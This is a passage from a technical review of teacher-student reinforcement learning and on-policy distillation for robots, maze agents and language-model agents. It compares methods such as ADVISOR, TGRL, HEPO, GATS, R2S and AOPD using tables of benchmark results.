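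Weihs and colleagues tested the method on thirteen tasks. In one of them, Poisoned Doors, the first door gives a reward of 1 but needs a code that the student doesn't know. The other doors are unlocked. One gives a reward of 2 and the rest give −2. The teacher always opens the door that gives 2, but the student can't tell which one that is. With four doors in total, an imitator therefore picks one of the three unlocked doors at random and averages −0.67. Starting with imitation is harmful here because the student must unlearn its habit of choosing unlocked doors before it can discover the code.

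Eight of the tasks are grid mazes with a maximum score of 1. For these and Poisoned Doors, the team trained each of 15 methods with 50 random settings and estimated the best result that ten tries would give. The table groups the methods into families.

| Training | Poisoned Doors | Lava maze | Lava maze, random advice near the goal | Lava maze, "once switch" version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
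| Imitation only | −0.59 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Both, in sequence or with a constant weight | −0.17 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Based on recorded demonstrations | −0.09 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0 |
| ADVISOR | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

In the ordinary lava maze, nearly every method with a teacher does well, and a separate weight for each state adds almost nothing. Separate weights make a large difference where the teacher's advice is good in some states and useless in others. In Poisoned Doors, students trained on the task reward alone never found the code, so the teacher's advice must have helped even there.

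The results were less one-sided in realistic indoor simulators. ADVISOR reached a given position in 88.2% of episodes, compared with 79.0% for the task reward alone and 78.2% for a constant mixture. When the student had to find a type of object, ADVISOR's success rate after a tenth of the training was 22.7%, against 11.1% for the task reward alone, but it finished slightly behind, at 29.9% against 31.6%. The constant mixture finished at 19.8%, so keeping the imitation term throughout training lowered final performance on that task.

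Weihs and colleagues also varied how far the teacher and student could see in a grid world. A student trained only to imitate was nearly optimal when both saw equally far, but did much worse when the teacher saw even slightly further. The largest differences in sight didn't always give the worst results.

ADVISOR protects the student from bad advice, but sometimes only by ignoring the teacher entirely. Li and colleagues tested it on a simulated four-legged robot with a trained teacher. It worked well when the student had the same observations as the teacher. When they removed joint velocities from the student's observations, ADVISOR became ordinary reinforcement learning, and the effort of training the teacher was wasted.

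ADVISOR can also discard the teacher too late. In a maze designed by Shenfeld and colleagues, a corridor forks, with a goal on one side and a trap on the other. The two swap places at random, and the student can tell them apart only after touching a button elsewhere in the maze. The teacher's steps are easy to predict all the way to the fork, so ADVISOR's weight on imitation stays near 1 and the student learns to walk past the button. The weight drops only at the fork, when the student already needs the information. Shenfeld and colleagues adapted ADVISOR to another learning algorithm and found that their version did no better in this maze than pure imitation.

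### Comparing the student with an untaught one

TGRL, which Shenfeld and colleagues propose instead, uses one weight for all states and sets it by experiment. A second student learns the same task from the task reward alone. The method maximises

J_R(π) + α·J_I(π), subject to J_R(π) ≥ J_R(π_R)

Here J_R is the expected task return and J_I is the imitation return, which is higher when the teacher gives the student's actions a higher probability. The student trained with the teacher is π, and the one trained without it is π_R. The constraint requires the student to do no worse with a teacher than without one.

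The standard way to handle such a constraint is to add it to the objective with a multiplier m, which is zero or more:

J_R(π) + α·J_I(π) + m·[J_R(π) − J_R(π_R)]

The taught student can't change J_R(π_R), so that part doesn't affect its best policy. Collecting the other terms and dividing by 1 + m leaves

J_R(π) + β·J_I(π), with β = α/(1 + m)

The weight on the teacher can therefore lie anywhere between 0 and α. After each round of training, the method updates the multiplier with a small step size η:

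m ← m − η·[J_R(π) − J_R(π_R)]

If the taught student is ahead, m falls and the teacher's weight rises. If the untaught student is ahead, m rises and the teacher's weight falls. With α = 1, multipliers of 0, 3 and 9 give mixing weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.09. (The paper calls the multiplier λ, and its pseudocode has the opposite sign in the update, which would reverse the rule.)

Measuring the performance difference between the students with new episodes would take a lot of extra data, so TGRL estimates it from stored episodes. Each student collects half of the episodes, and both learn from all of them. Sharing episodes also keeps the untaught student from falling too far behind. If the untaught student learned nothing, the taught student would satisfy the constraint however badly it performed, and the teacher's weight would rise to α and stay there.

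In the hardest test, a simulated robot hand had to turn a pen to a target position. The teacher knew the pen's position and velocity, while the student had only touch sensors and its own joint positions, so it had to feel along the pen. The teacher succeeded in 78% of attempts. Students reached 47% with the task reward alone, 54% with imitation alone and 73% with TGRL.

In the paper's learning curves, TGRL also ended above every constant weight tested. Its weight started high and fell as the student improved, much like the schedules in kickstarting. The comparison didn't include such a schedule, so it is stronger evidence for changing the weight than for TGRL's way of changing it.

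On four other tasks, including the maze with the button, TGRL was the only method that did well on all of them. COSIL, which adjusts the imitation weight to keep the student at a chosen distance from the teacher, did about as well on three of the four when Shenfeld and colleagues picked the best of eight distances for each task. Its average across the eight distances was far worse. Potential-based shaping, using the values of a student trained by imitation, was slower and less reliable.

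A student can also outperform a mediocre teacher with this method. In the maze with the button, students succeeded every time, even when the teacher reached the goal in only 40% of episodes. In a lava maze, where students trained on the task reward alone never succeeded, a teacher with an 80% success rate produced students with 97%, and one with 40% produced students with 65%. Shenfeld and colleagues warn that the method can get stuck if the student must move far from the teacher's behavior before its results improve, since every intermediate policy then looks worse than imitation.

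### A constraint instead of a competition term

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, use a similar constraint for hand-written rewards. Engineers often add such heuristic rewards to a sparse task reward, for example for moving a robot's gripper closer to a handle. Like a mediocre teacher, a heuristic speeds up learning but can hold the robot back later. Their method, HEPO, maximises

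J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

where J is the task return and H the heuristic return. The comparison policy π_H learns at the same time from the heuristic reward alone. With a multiplier m, the student maximises (1 + m)·J(π) + H(π), and m rises whenever the student does worse at the task than π_H.

The constraint doesn't reward the size of the student's lead, whereas a competition term would reward winning by 10 more than winning by 5. While the student is behind π_H, the task reward gets extra weight. Once the student is ahead, the extra weight shrinks until the task and heuristic rewards count equally, and any further improvement has to come from the ordinary task reward. The standard also moves, because π_H keeps learning.

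Lee and colleagues ran HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks with carefully engineered heuristics. HEPO had a 62% chance of beating a policy trained on the heuristic alone, a modest but statistically reliable advantage. A constant mixture of the two rewards did slightly worse than the heuristic alone. Potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone, since preserving the best policy doesn't make it easier to find.

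HEPO's advantage was larger with poor heuristics. Twelve graduate students wrote heuristic reward functions for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. With these heuristics, ordinary training scored 0.44 and HEPO scored 0.94, on a scale where 1 is the result of ordinary training with the experts' heuristic. Two of the twelve functions had a sign error that rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

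The choice of comparison policy also matters for TGRL. On three tasks, Lee and colleagues replaced HEPO's comparison policy, π_H, with one trained on the task reward alone, as in TGRL. Performance dropped, sometimes below that of the heuristic alone, because the task-only policy was so weak that the constraint was easy to satisfy. HEPO is not guaranteed to reach the best policy, and training two policies at once takes a lot of memory for large models.

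### Rewarding the student for looking

Another remedy keeps the teacher fixed and rewards the student directly for finding the missing information. *Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that answer questions about images. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original student, but it sees an enlarged crop of the part of the image that contains the answer. That part takes up about 1% of the student's image and 68% of the teacher's.

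The student's average divergence from the teacher is the sum of two parts. The first is the distance between the student and the averaged teacher of Weihs and colleagues, which training can reduce to zero. The second is the distance between the averaged teacher and the real one, which training cannot reduce while the student's view stays the same. In the two-door example, the second part is log 2.

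Students trained with four published methods copied the teacher's confidence without seeing what the teacher saw. They said "yes" to false statements about images 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the original model did. The original model used its zoom tool on every question, but the students used it on only 7% to 59% of questions because they were imitating a teacher that never needed to zoom.

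LEAP rewards the student when the region it zooms in on overlaps the teacher's crop. It also trains the student to zoom on questions it tends to get wrong without zooming. Together, these brought zooming back to 87% of questions. A 4-billion-parameter student averaged 82.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 76.8% for plain imitation and 80.5% for the best earlier method. The student still agreed with false statements more often than the original model did, by about 10 points. The method also requires knowing where the answer is in each training image.

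### Changing the teacher instead

The teacher can also change to suit the student, even indirectly. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) found that a teacher trained with extra noise in its movements can be better to imitate than one trained for the exact task. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) trains both together and penalises the teacher for entering states where the student can't predict its actions. In one test, a drone had to avoid pillars. The teacher knew where the pillars were and didn't need to face them, while the student had only a forward camera. With the penalty, the teacher learned to point the camera where it was flying. The student then succeeded in 46% of flights, compared with 38% without the penalty and at most 35% for the other methods.

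A penalty adds another weight to tune, this time in the teacher's reward. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) avoid this by hiding the extra information from the teacher. They introduced the approach in May in *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning*, with tests in two environments, and followed it in November with *RAIL* (2026), which added two more.

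RAIL trains two encoders, networks that turn the teacher's and student's observations into short lists of numbers. The encoders are trained to produce nearly identical lists for observations from the same moment and different lists for observations from different moments. Only information that both teacher and student can observe helps with this, so the encoders tend to discard the rest. A single policy is then trained on the task by reinforcement learning, with the teacher's list as its input. The student uses the same policy with its own encoder. Since the student doesn't have to copy any actions, the method needs no imitation term.

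The policy's training must not alter the encoders, because private information would then leak back in, since it earns more reward. In a task called Corners, the goal is in one of four corners, and only the teacher can see which. When the policy's training could alter the encoders, the student's success rate fell from 100% to 28%. With the encoders protected, a separate network predicted the goal corner from the teacher's list correctly 25.4% of the time, which is about chance.

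The table gives the student's success rate, except for the running robot, where it gives the student's return. DAgger and COSIL use a fixed teacher. SITT is the penalty method of Messikommer and colleagues.

| Training | Corners | Maze with a narrow view | Collecting boxes in a room | Running robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
| COSIL | 28% | 0% | 8% | −308 |
| SITT | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
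| Task reward only | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |

A student trained without a teacher did better than all three earlier methods in three of the four tasks. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the same information as the teacher, the earlier methods matched the teacher or came close, so the missing information had caused their poor results. But the comparison leaves out ADVISOR and TGRL, which can use the task reward when the teacher doesn't help. It also tests COSIL at only one distance, although Shenfeld and colleagues had found that its results depend heavily on the distance chosen.

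RAIL has to train a new teacher instead of starting with a fixed one, so a team that already has a game solver, a hand-written program or an agent trained with a lot of compute can't use it as the teacher. The method also needs the teacher's and the student's views of the same moment, which a simulator can supply but separate recordings usually can't.

The new teacher also cannot do anything that required the extra information. In Corners, a teacher that knows the goal can reach it in 4 moves from the centre of the 9-by-9 grid, while one that has to visit the corners in turn needs 16 on average. Both score 100% because an episode allows 60 moves and the table reports only the success rate.

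A teacher that keeps changing can't serve as a standard for the student either. Since the teacher and student share one policy, a reward for beating the teacher would measure only differences between their encoders.

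## Language-model agents taught by a fixed model

A language-model agent usually reads the same text as its teacher, so the teacher rarely has information the agent lacks. The agent reads a description of its situation, writes a reply that ends in a command, reads the result and continues, often for dozens of turns. It earns a reward only if it finishes the task. A frozen language model can provide feedback on each token the agent writes by giving its own probability for that token. Unlike the solvers that graded puzzle moves, such a teacher is available for almost any task described in text, but nothing guarantees that its scores are sound.

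Three simulated environments recur in this work. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores, such as putting a heated mug on a table. In WebShop, it must find and buy a product that fits a description, and in ScienceWorld, it carries out school science experiments.

### Withdrawing the teacher when the student catches up

GATS (gap-adaptive teacher scheduling), the method in *Guide, Then Let Go*, uses a fixed teacher, intermediate evaluations and an imitation term. Its competition term is just the task reward, and the comparison between student and teacher affects only the weight.

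The task reward enters through GRPO, a standard algorithm that samples eight attempts at each task. As in *CAST*, it compares each attempt with the group's average, and it then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model succeeded in one of 384 WebShop attempts, so almost every group would have consisted of failures and the model would have learned nothing from them.

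The imitation term is on-policy distillation. Each token the student writes gets the score

log π_T(token) − log π_S(token)

This is the KL penalty token by token, with its sign reversed. GATS adds the two losses:

ℓ_GRPO + λ_t·ℓ_distillation, with λ_t = max(1 − M_S/M_T, 0)

M_T is the teacher's success rate, averaged over the last five steps of its training. M_S is the student's success rate, averaged over its five most recent updates. The weight starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 when the student succeeds half as often as the teacher. In this report's notation, these values correspond to mixing weights of 0.5 and 0.33. Once M_S reaches M_T, GATS stops using the teacher, even if M_S later falls below M_T again.

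The choice of this moment is based on a separate test in ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. The team took eight checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter student and trained each for 15 more steps, once with the task reward alone and once with distillation added. The table shows five of the eight checkpoints.

| Teacher's lead at the start (percentage points) | Effect of adding distillation (percentage points) |
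|---|---|
| 41.3 | +14.1 |
| 19.0 | +5.2 |
| 9.6 | +2.2 |
| −0.8 | −3.0 |
| −9.9 | −20.8 |

The teacher helped until the student surpassed it, and then did harm. A student that started ten points ahead of its teacher finished 21 points lower than it would have with the task reward alone.

In the main experiments, the teachers were smaller than their students and had already learned the task by reinforcement learning. The next table gives success rates during training for a 3-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student. All methods used the same amount of computing, including the computing used to train the teacher.

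| Environment | Teacher's reference M_T | Task reward only | Constant weight of 1 | GATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| WebShop | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

With a constant weight, the student learned quickly and then levelled off almost exactly at the teacher's success rate in two of the environments. In ScienceWorld, it ended somewhat above that rate. With GATS, the student kept improving after the teacher was gone and passed the reference in every environment.

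Tests on new tasks showed the same pattern. These figures are averages over five sets of tasks, with sizes in billions of parameters.

| Training | 1.5 teaches 7 | 1.5 teaches 14 | 3 teaches 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 40.9% | 40.9% | 50.8% |
| Task reward only | 53.0% | 61.9% | 53.0% |
| Constant weight | 39.1% | 40.9% | 51.2% |
| GATS | 64.8% | 66.3% | 64.7% |

The students with a constant weight finished within two points of their teachers in all three pairings, even where the task reward alone led to scores 14 to 21 points higher. In the clearest case, the largest student in ScienceWorld completed 25% of familiar kinds of task before any training, while its small teacher completed 13%. After 150 updates with a constant weight, the student had fallen to 17%. GATS avoided this drop but gained almost nothing from such a weak teacher, ending at 52.1% compared with 51.6% for the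 task reward alone.

There is weaker evidence that the weight should follow the gap rather than simply fade. A linear fade over 20 updates averaged 68.3% on three tests, close to GATS's 69.7%. *Guide, Then Let Go* also tried fades that reached zero at the update where GATS had withdrawn the teacher. In WebShop this was update 29, and the student scored 65.9%, ten points below GATS. But fades over 20 and 40 updates scored 74.0% and 75.0%, so the low result at 29 is probably mostly chance. As with kickstarting, the practical advantage of the adaptive weight is that nobody has to search for a good schedule.

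### A poor player whose judgements teach well

GATS needs a teacher that can do the task, but *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used one that usually fails at it. The teacher, JEV, is a decision model, which outputs a probability for each possible answer to a question, or a score from 0 to 1 for a yes/no question, rather than text. JEV completed 42.9% of ALFWorld tasks when it chose the actions itself, while a 1.5-billion-parameter student that learned from its scores completed 82.9%.

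After each attempt, JEV reads the goal and the full record of observations and actions, without being told the outcome. For every action it answers whether that action helped to achieve the goal. The credit for the action is

outcome credit + 0.5·(s − s̄)

where s is JEV's score and s̄ is the average score in the group of eight attempts. The outcome credit comes from GRPO.

This design has a fixed teacher and intermediate evaluations but no imitation term, since the score doesn't depend on what JEV would have done. It also has no term comparing the student's result with JEV's. The weight stayed at 0.5, and the student still finished 40 points above its teacher. A constant weight therefore doesn't keep the student from surpassing its teacher unless it applies to an imitation term.

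The scores are small compared with the outcome credit. On average, JEV scored actions that achieved a subgoal 0.36 higher than actions that changed nothing, or 0.18 higher after weighting. In a group where half the attempts succeed, GRPO gives each action +1 or −1. The scores therefore mostly redistribute credit within an attempt. When all eight attempts fail, the scores are the only signal.

As a player, JEV struggles when subgoals must be done in order. It completed 70.8% of tasks with two independent parts, such as putting two pencils in a drawer, but only 14.7% of tasks where one part had to come first. Liu and colleagues collected 116 situations in which the agent stood at the destination with an object it still had to clean, heat or cool. JEV gave 64% of its probability to putting the object down and 15% to the necessary first step. When they removed the placement from the goal, JEV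 gave the necessary step 78%. It could identify the right step, but favored the easier subgoal when the goal included both. Adding a hint about dependencies to the prompt hardly helped any of the six models they tested.

Seeing the rest of the attempt largely corrects this error. In one attempt, the agent put a cold mug in a cabinet, took it out, heated it and put it back. The table gives JEV's scores for some of these actions.

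| Action | Seeing only the attempt so far | Seeing the whole attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.70 |

To value the trip to the microwave in advance, JEV has to predict what the trip will make possible. Afterwards, the record contains the heated mug and the finished task. The correction is incomplete because the premature placement still scores 0.60.

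What JEV is asked matters as much as how much of the attempt it sees. Liu and colleagues also asked it, after each action, whether the task would succeed. When JEV could see the whole attempt, the answer to that question was the same at every step, and the gap between useful and useless actions shrank from 0.36 to 0.05. In terms of Ross and Bagnell's step scores, this second question is about the value of a state, while the first is about something closer to the change in value.

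| JEV sees | Question about each action | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| (task reward only) | none | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Attempt so far | Will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Attempt so far | Did it help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole attempt | Will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole attempt | Did it help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

With the best version, the 1.5-billion-parameter student did especially well on tasks with a fixed order, completing 86.8% of them. It also beat a 7-billion-parameter student trained on the task reward alone. JEV's scores cost $22 to $30 per training run. The figures for the task reward alone come from an earlier paper instead of new runs, so the differences among the four taught versions are firmer evidence than the gain over that baseline.

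### A teacher whose scores let the student stall

The teacher assigns each token a probability without seeing what comes after it. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (Zhao and Yu, 2026) studies how this affects agents trained with on-policy distillation alone (λ = 1). The main pair was a 9-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, both from the Qwen3.5 family.

The usual explanation for poor results is that the student's mistakes lead it into situations the teacher can't handle. Zhao and Yu tested this by finding the turns late in the student's attempts where the student and teacher disagreed most. They then let the teacher take over from each of these turns eight times.

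| From the same situations | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student finished the task | 39.9% | 6.1% | 18.6% |
| Teacher finished the task | 44.2% | 10.2% | 27.5% |
| Student's failures that a takeover rescued | 45.2% | 14.4% | 51.7% |

The teacher did better than the student in every environment, so it could handle some of these situations. But its margins were modest, and in WebShop nine in ten takeovers still failed.

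Zhao and Yu blame the way the teacher scores. It is reasonable for a student to write that it should look once more and then do so, so the teacher gives such words a fair probability each time, and no token is penalized for using up a turn. Training on the task reward would give the attempt zero once its turns ran out, but pure distillation has no such correction. When Zhao and Yu added one of the teacher's successful takeovers to the teacher's context, the probabilities it gave the student's hedging words fell by 8% to 13% and those for words about searching fell by 6% to 17%, compared with 4% to 5% for the rest of the student's reasoning.

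They call the difference between what the teacher can do and what its scores encourage the rollout–scorer gap. Part of the problem is simpler, however, because the student largely learned to run out of turns from a teacher that often does so itself. Acting alone, the teacher ran out of turns in 40% of familiar ALFWorld tasks, 57% of WebShop tasks and 36% of familiar ScienceWorld tasks. The distilled student did so in 34%, 56% and 32%.

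The repair, called R2S, changes the teacher before distillation begins. The untrained student first attempts the training tasks. In each attempt, R2S finds the turn where the student's reasoning differs most from the teacher's and has the teacher take over from that turn eight times. If enough of these takeovers pass a check, R2S keeps the shortest one that passes. The check can be a language-model judge or agreement among the takeovers, so it doesn't need the task reward.

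The original teacher then scores the rest of the student's own attempt, with the chosen takeover in the teacher's context. A copy of the teacher learns to give the same scores without the takeover. This copy is then frozen and serves as the teacher in ordinary on-policy distillation.

| Success of the 4-billion-parameter student | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original teacher acting alone, for comparison | 63.1% | 33.5% | 32.0% |
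| Distilled from the original teacher | 65.8% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained to reproduce the takeovers | 76.8% | 46.7% | 41.0% |
| Distilled from the repaired teacher | 81.9% | 55.9% | 47.8% |

With the original teacher, the student finished within three points of the teacher's level, as the formula predicts at λ = 1. With the repaired teacher, it finished 16 to 22 points above the original teacher's level and ran out of turns about half as often. It saved time mostly by searching less. In ALFWorld, it spent 11.4 turns per attempt moving and looking around, down from 15.9, and about as many as before on the task itself.

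The third row of the table is a control that trains the teacher to reproduce its own short, successful takeovers as ordinary text. It gave about half to two-thirds of the improvement, so much of the gain comes from selecting the teacher's best attempts, and the rest comes from scoring the student's text with hindsight.

R2S outperformed three other distillation methods in all twelve combinations of teacher, student and environment, beating the best of them by 12.8 points on average. It didn't need a larger teacher: when the 4-billion-parameter model taught itself after the same kind of repair, its ALFWorld score rose to 72.7%, compared with 49.9% without the repair. But the method needs up to 19,200 takeover episodes and an environment that can return to an earlier state.

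### Penalties for format and length

A teacher's scores can also conflict with the way the student writes. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a training method that uses no teacher and compared it with several others, including on-policy distillation. For the distillation comparison, they added the token scores of a frozen 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to ordinary reinforcement learning for a 4-billion-parameter student. The student reached 41.2% in ALFWorld and 36.3% in ScienceWorld, compared with averages of 63.5% and 39.3% without the teacher.

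The student had to put its command between tags so that a program could find it. In ALFWorld, the teacher gave those tags a low probability, so its scores discouraged tokens that every action needed. In ScienceWorld, the teacher's scores penalised the student's reasoning by about 63 nats per reply (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). The median reply shrank from 77 tokens to 12 within the first four rounds of training with the teacher.

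A penalty of 63 over 77 tokens is only about 0.8 per token, which means the teacher gave a typical token a little under half the student's probability. Mild disagreement about style can produce such a total. The average distillation score at any position is −KL(π_S‖π_T), which is never positive. If the student is trained on a reply's total score, each additional token lowers that total on average unless the two models agree exactly, so the student can easily improve it by leaving out the reasoning.

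By the standard of GATS, Gao and colleagues should have dropped this teacher almost immediately in ALFWorld. Acting alone, it completed 13.5% of tasks, while their starting student already completed 27.0%. In ScienceWorld the teacher did better than the student, 26.4% to 20.8%, so comparing success rates, which don't measure whether the two models write in the same style, wouldn't have prevented the collapse in length.

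Averaging the scores over the reply instead of adding them up creates a different loophole. Suppose the mistakes in a wrong answer of 20 tokens score −10 in total, an average of −0.5 per token. If the student adds 180 harmless tokens that each score 0, the average rises to −0.05, but the answer is still wrong. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* reports both kinds of failure. One student's replies grew until they hit the length limit, and another student began producing short outputs, which further training reinforced.

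Replies can also grow longer because the student and teacher end them with different special tokens, as may happen when the student has had no post-training. The teacher then gives the student's end token a very low probability, so distillation trains the student not to stop. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) fixed this by treating the two tokens as a single stop action when comparing probabilities. Letting either token end a reply was not enough to restore normal lengths, because the training signal still penalised stopping. Faults like these are visible in the text, but a teacher can also pass on hidden traits through its scores.

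### Deciding at each token whether to follow

GATS keeps or drops the teacher for all tokens at once, but a teacher that is better overall can still mislead the student at particular points. *When to Follow the Teacher* tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher on 512 answers to reasoning problems. The experimenters replaced the student's token with the teacher's top choice at the point of greatest disagreement in each answer, then let the student finish. This turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%. Some of these reversals may have come from replacing a token at all, rather than from the quality of the new one.

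The teacher looks better when judged on whole steps of reasoning. In *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, He and Li (2026) examined 30,000 steps in mathematics and had the student finish 128 times from each version of a step they compared. The table shows how much each version changed the student's chance of success, compared with letting the student write the step from scratch.

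| Original attempt | Keep the student's step | Use the teacher's step |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | +0.032 | +0.007 |
| Failed | −0.021 | +0.064 |

The teacher's steps helped mainly where the student had failed. The student's column partly reflects selection, since a successful attempt tends to contain better steps than the student's average. Selection doesn't explain the difference in the teacher's column, though that difference may partly arise because successful attempts leave less room for improvement. In successful attempts, the steps the teacher rated as highly probable were, if anything, slightly less useful than the others. For this reason, He and Li use the teacher's scores only on failed attempts and reward the student's own reasoning on successful ones.

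Advantage-Based On-Policy Distillation (AOPD), the method of *When to Follow the Teacher*, makes this choice for every possible token. It maximises

Σ π_T(a)·A_S(a)·log π(a)

where A_S(a) is how much more reward the student can expect from writing token a and finishing by itself than from its average token. Ordinary distillation with the divergence KL(π_T‖π) has the same formula with A_S(a) replaced by 1, so it raises the probability of everything the teacher favours. AOPD lowers the probability of teacher actions that would hurt this student.

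In the earlier left/right task, the teacher goes left and earns 6, while going right and then making the better move earns 10. A student that has learned the better move but still goes left half the time earns 8 on average, so going left has an advantage of −2. Ordinary distillation would make the student more likely to go left, whereas AOPD makes it less likely to. The score has the same form as AggreVaTe's step scores, except that the student finishes the attempt instead of the teacher.

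Measuring A_S directly would require new attempts for every alternative token. AOPD estimates the objective from the student's normal attempts. Each token a that the student wrote contributes

(R − b)·[w·log π(a) − Σ π_T(a′)·log π(a′)], with w = π_T(a)/π_S(a)

Here R is the attempt's final reward, b is the average reward of the student's other attempts at the same problem, and π_S is the student that wrote the attempt. If the attempt did better than average, the update makes the student's token more likely, especially if the teacher also favours it, and makes the teacher's alternatives less likely. If the attempt did worse, the update does the opposite. AOPD limits w to 4 because a token the student rarely writes could otherwise dominate the update.

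This rule multiplies the reward and the teacher's probabilities instead of adding them, so it needs no mixing weight. After a small, exact update under AOPD, the expected advantage of the student's next action has the sign of Σ π_T·A_S², which is never negative, whereas under ordinary distillation it has the sign of Σ π_T·A_S, which can be negative. The paper also proves that adding the task reward to ordinary distillation doesn't solve the problem, because for any constant imitation weight there is a two-step task where a small update towards a better teacher lowers the student's expected reward.

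The guarantee still holds when the student starts as a copy of its teacher, so AOPD does not inherently limit the student to the teacher's performance. The proof assumes true advantages and unlimited control over the student's probabilities, conditions that actual training only approximates. The experiments used reasoning and coding problems, not agents. The table shows a 1.7-billion-parameter student with an external teacher of 4 billion parameters for mathematics and 8 billion for coding.

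| Training | OpenThoughts (mathematics) | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | HumanEval (coding) | MultiPL-E (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 14.7% | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Task reward only | 71.8% | 22.3% | 71.8% | 31.1% |
| Distillation only | 73.2% | 32.1% | 71.3% | 33.3% |
| Sum of both | 72.8% | 25.0% | 71.5% | 31.0% |
| AOPD | 78.4% | 35.0% | 74.4% | 32.5% |

AOPD came first on three of these four tests. The sum of the two signals did worse than distillation alone on AIME, which is possible under the theory. In other experiments, the teacher was the student itself with access to the solution. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on medical questions with AOPD, up from 72.1% with ordinary distillation. But AOPD reduced another model's score on a small set of biology questions from 36% to 32%.

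Chen and Pang (2026), in *Residual Advantage*, keep the sum but change the teacher's part of it. Let p be the student's probabilities and q the teacher's, and let d = q − p. The score of token a is

A_d(a) = d(a) − Σ p(v)·d(v)

which compares the teacher's preference for a with its preference for what the student would otherwise have written. Suppose the student is choosing among three tokens:

| Token | Student p | Teacher q | d | A_d | log(q/p) |
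|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.20 | −0.92 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.00 | −0.41 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 | +0.50 | +1.10 |

The usual log-ratio penalises the second token because the teacher gives it a lower probability than the student does. Residual Advantage scores it as neutral because the student's average choice is no better by this measure. The score always lies between −0.5 and 2. If the student gives a token a probability of 1% and the teacher gives it one in a million, the log-ratio is −9.2, while d is only −0.01.

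The credit for the token at position t is then

A_t = A_V + λ·(A_d,t − average of A_d over the reply), with λ = 10

where A_V is the outcome credit for the whole reply. Subtracting the average means that the reply's mean credit depends only on the outcome, and the teacher just redistributes credit among the tokens. That should also make it harder for a student to gain by changing the length of its replies, although Chen and Pang didn't set out to test this. The teacher's part shrinks by itself as p approaches q, so there is no schedule. It is also small wherever the student is already sure of its choice.

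An 8-billion-parameter teacher guided students of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on three mathematics tests. Adding Residual Advantage to two reinforcement learning algorithms improved the results in all 24 comparisons. Adding it to GRPO raised average accuracy from 27.5% to 29.9% for the smaller student and from 35.8% to 37.6% for the larger one. Distillation alone gave 27.5% and 34.6%. The teacher scored 44.0%, well above every student, so these results don't show whether the method lets a student surpass its teacher.

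Chen and Pang also varied the amount of guidance, λ, using the smaller student and the other algorithm, REINFORCE++. Accuracy was 28.8% at λ = 5 and 29.3% at both 10 and 20, but results varied much more between runs at 20. They then added a direct push towards the teacher's most probable token wherever the student had written a different one. This lowered accuracy by about two points at every weight, although the same push slightly helped a student trained by distillation alone.

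In another version, the teacher learns from the rewards of the student's attempts instead of staying frozen. The students' average accuracy rose by another 1.0 to 1.5 points, while the teachers' accuracy fell by 0.8 to 2.3 points.

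## StarCraft and Diplomacy agents kept close to human play

For the video game StarCraft II and the board game Diplomacy, the frozen teacher was a model trained to predict what people would do. DeepMind used one for its StarCraft agent AlphaStar in 2019, and Meta used several for its Diplomacy agents over the following years. The imitation term was mainly a KL penalty for diverging from this model. The competition term rewarded winning, mostly against other agents and copies of the student. Neither project rewarded the student for beating the human model itself. In Diplomacy, staying close to the human model helped the student win.

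### Learning StarCraft from replays

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, put up buildings and command armies in real time. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, each chosen from roughly 10²⁶ possibilities. Neither player can see everything the other is doing.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained a network to predict human actions from 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players. They then refined it on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. They also summarized the player's strategy in each game as the first 20 buildings and units, in order, and a list of the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared. The network usually received this summary as an input, so it learned to carry out a given plan.

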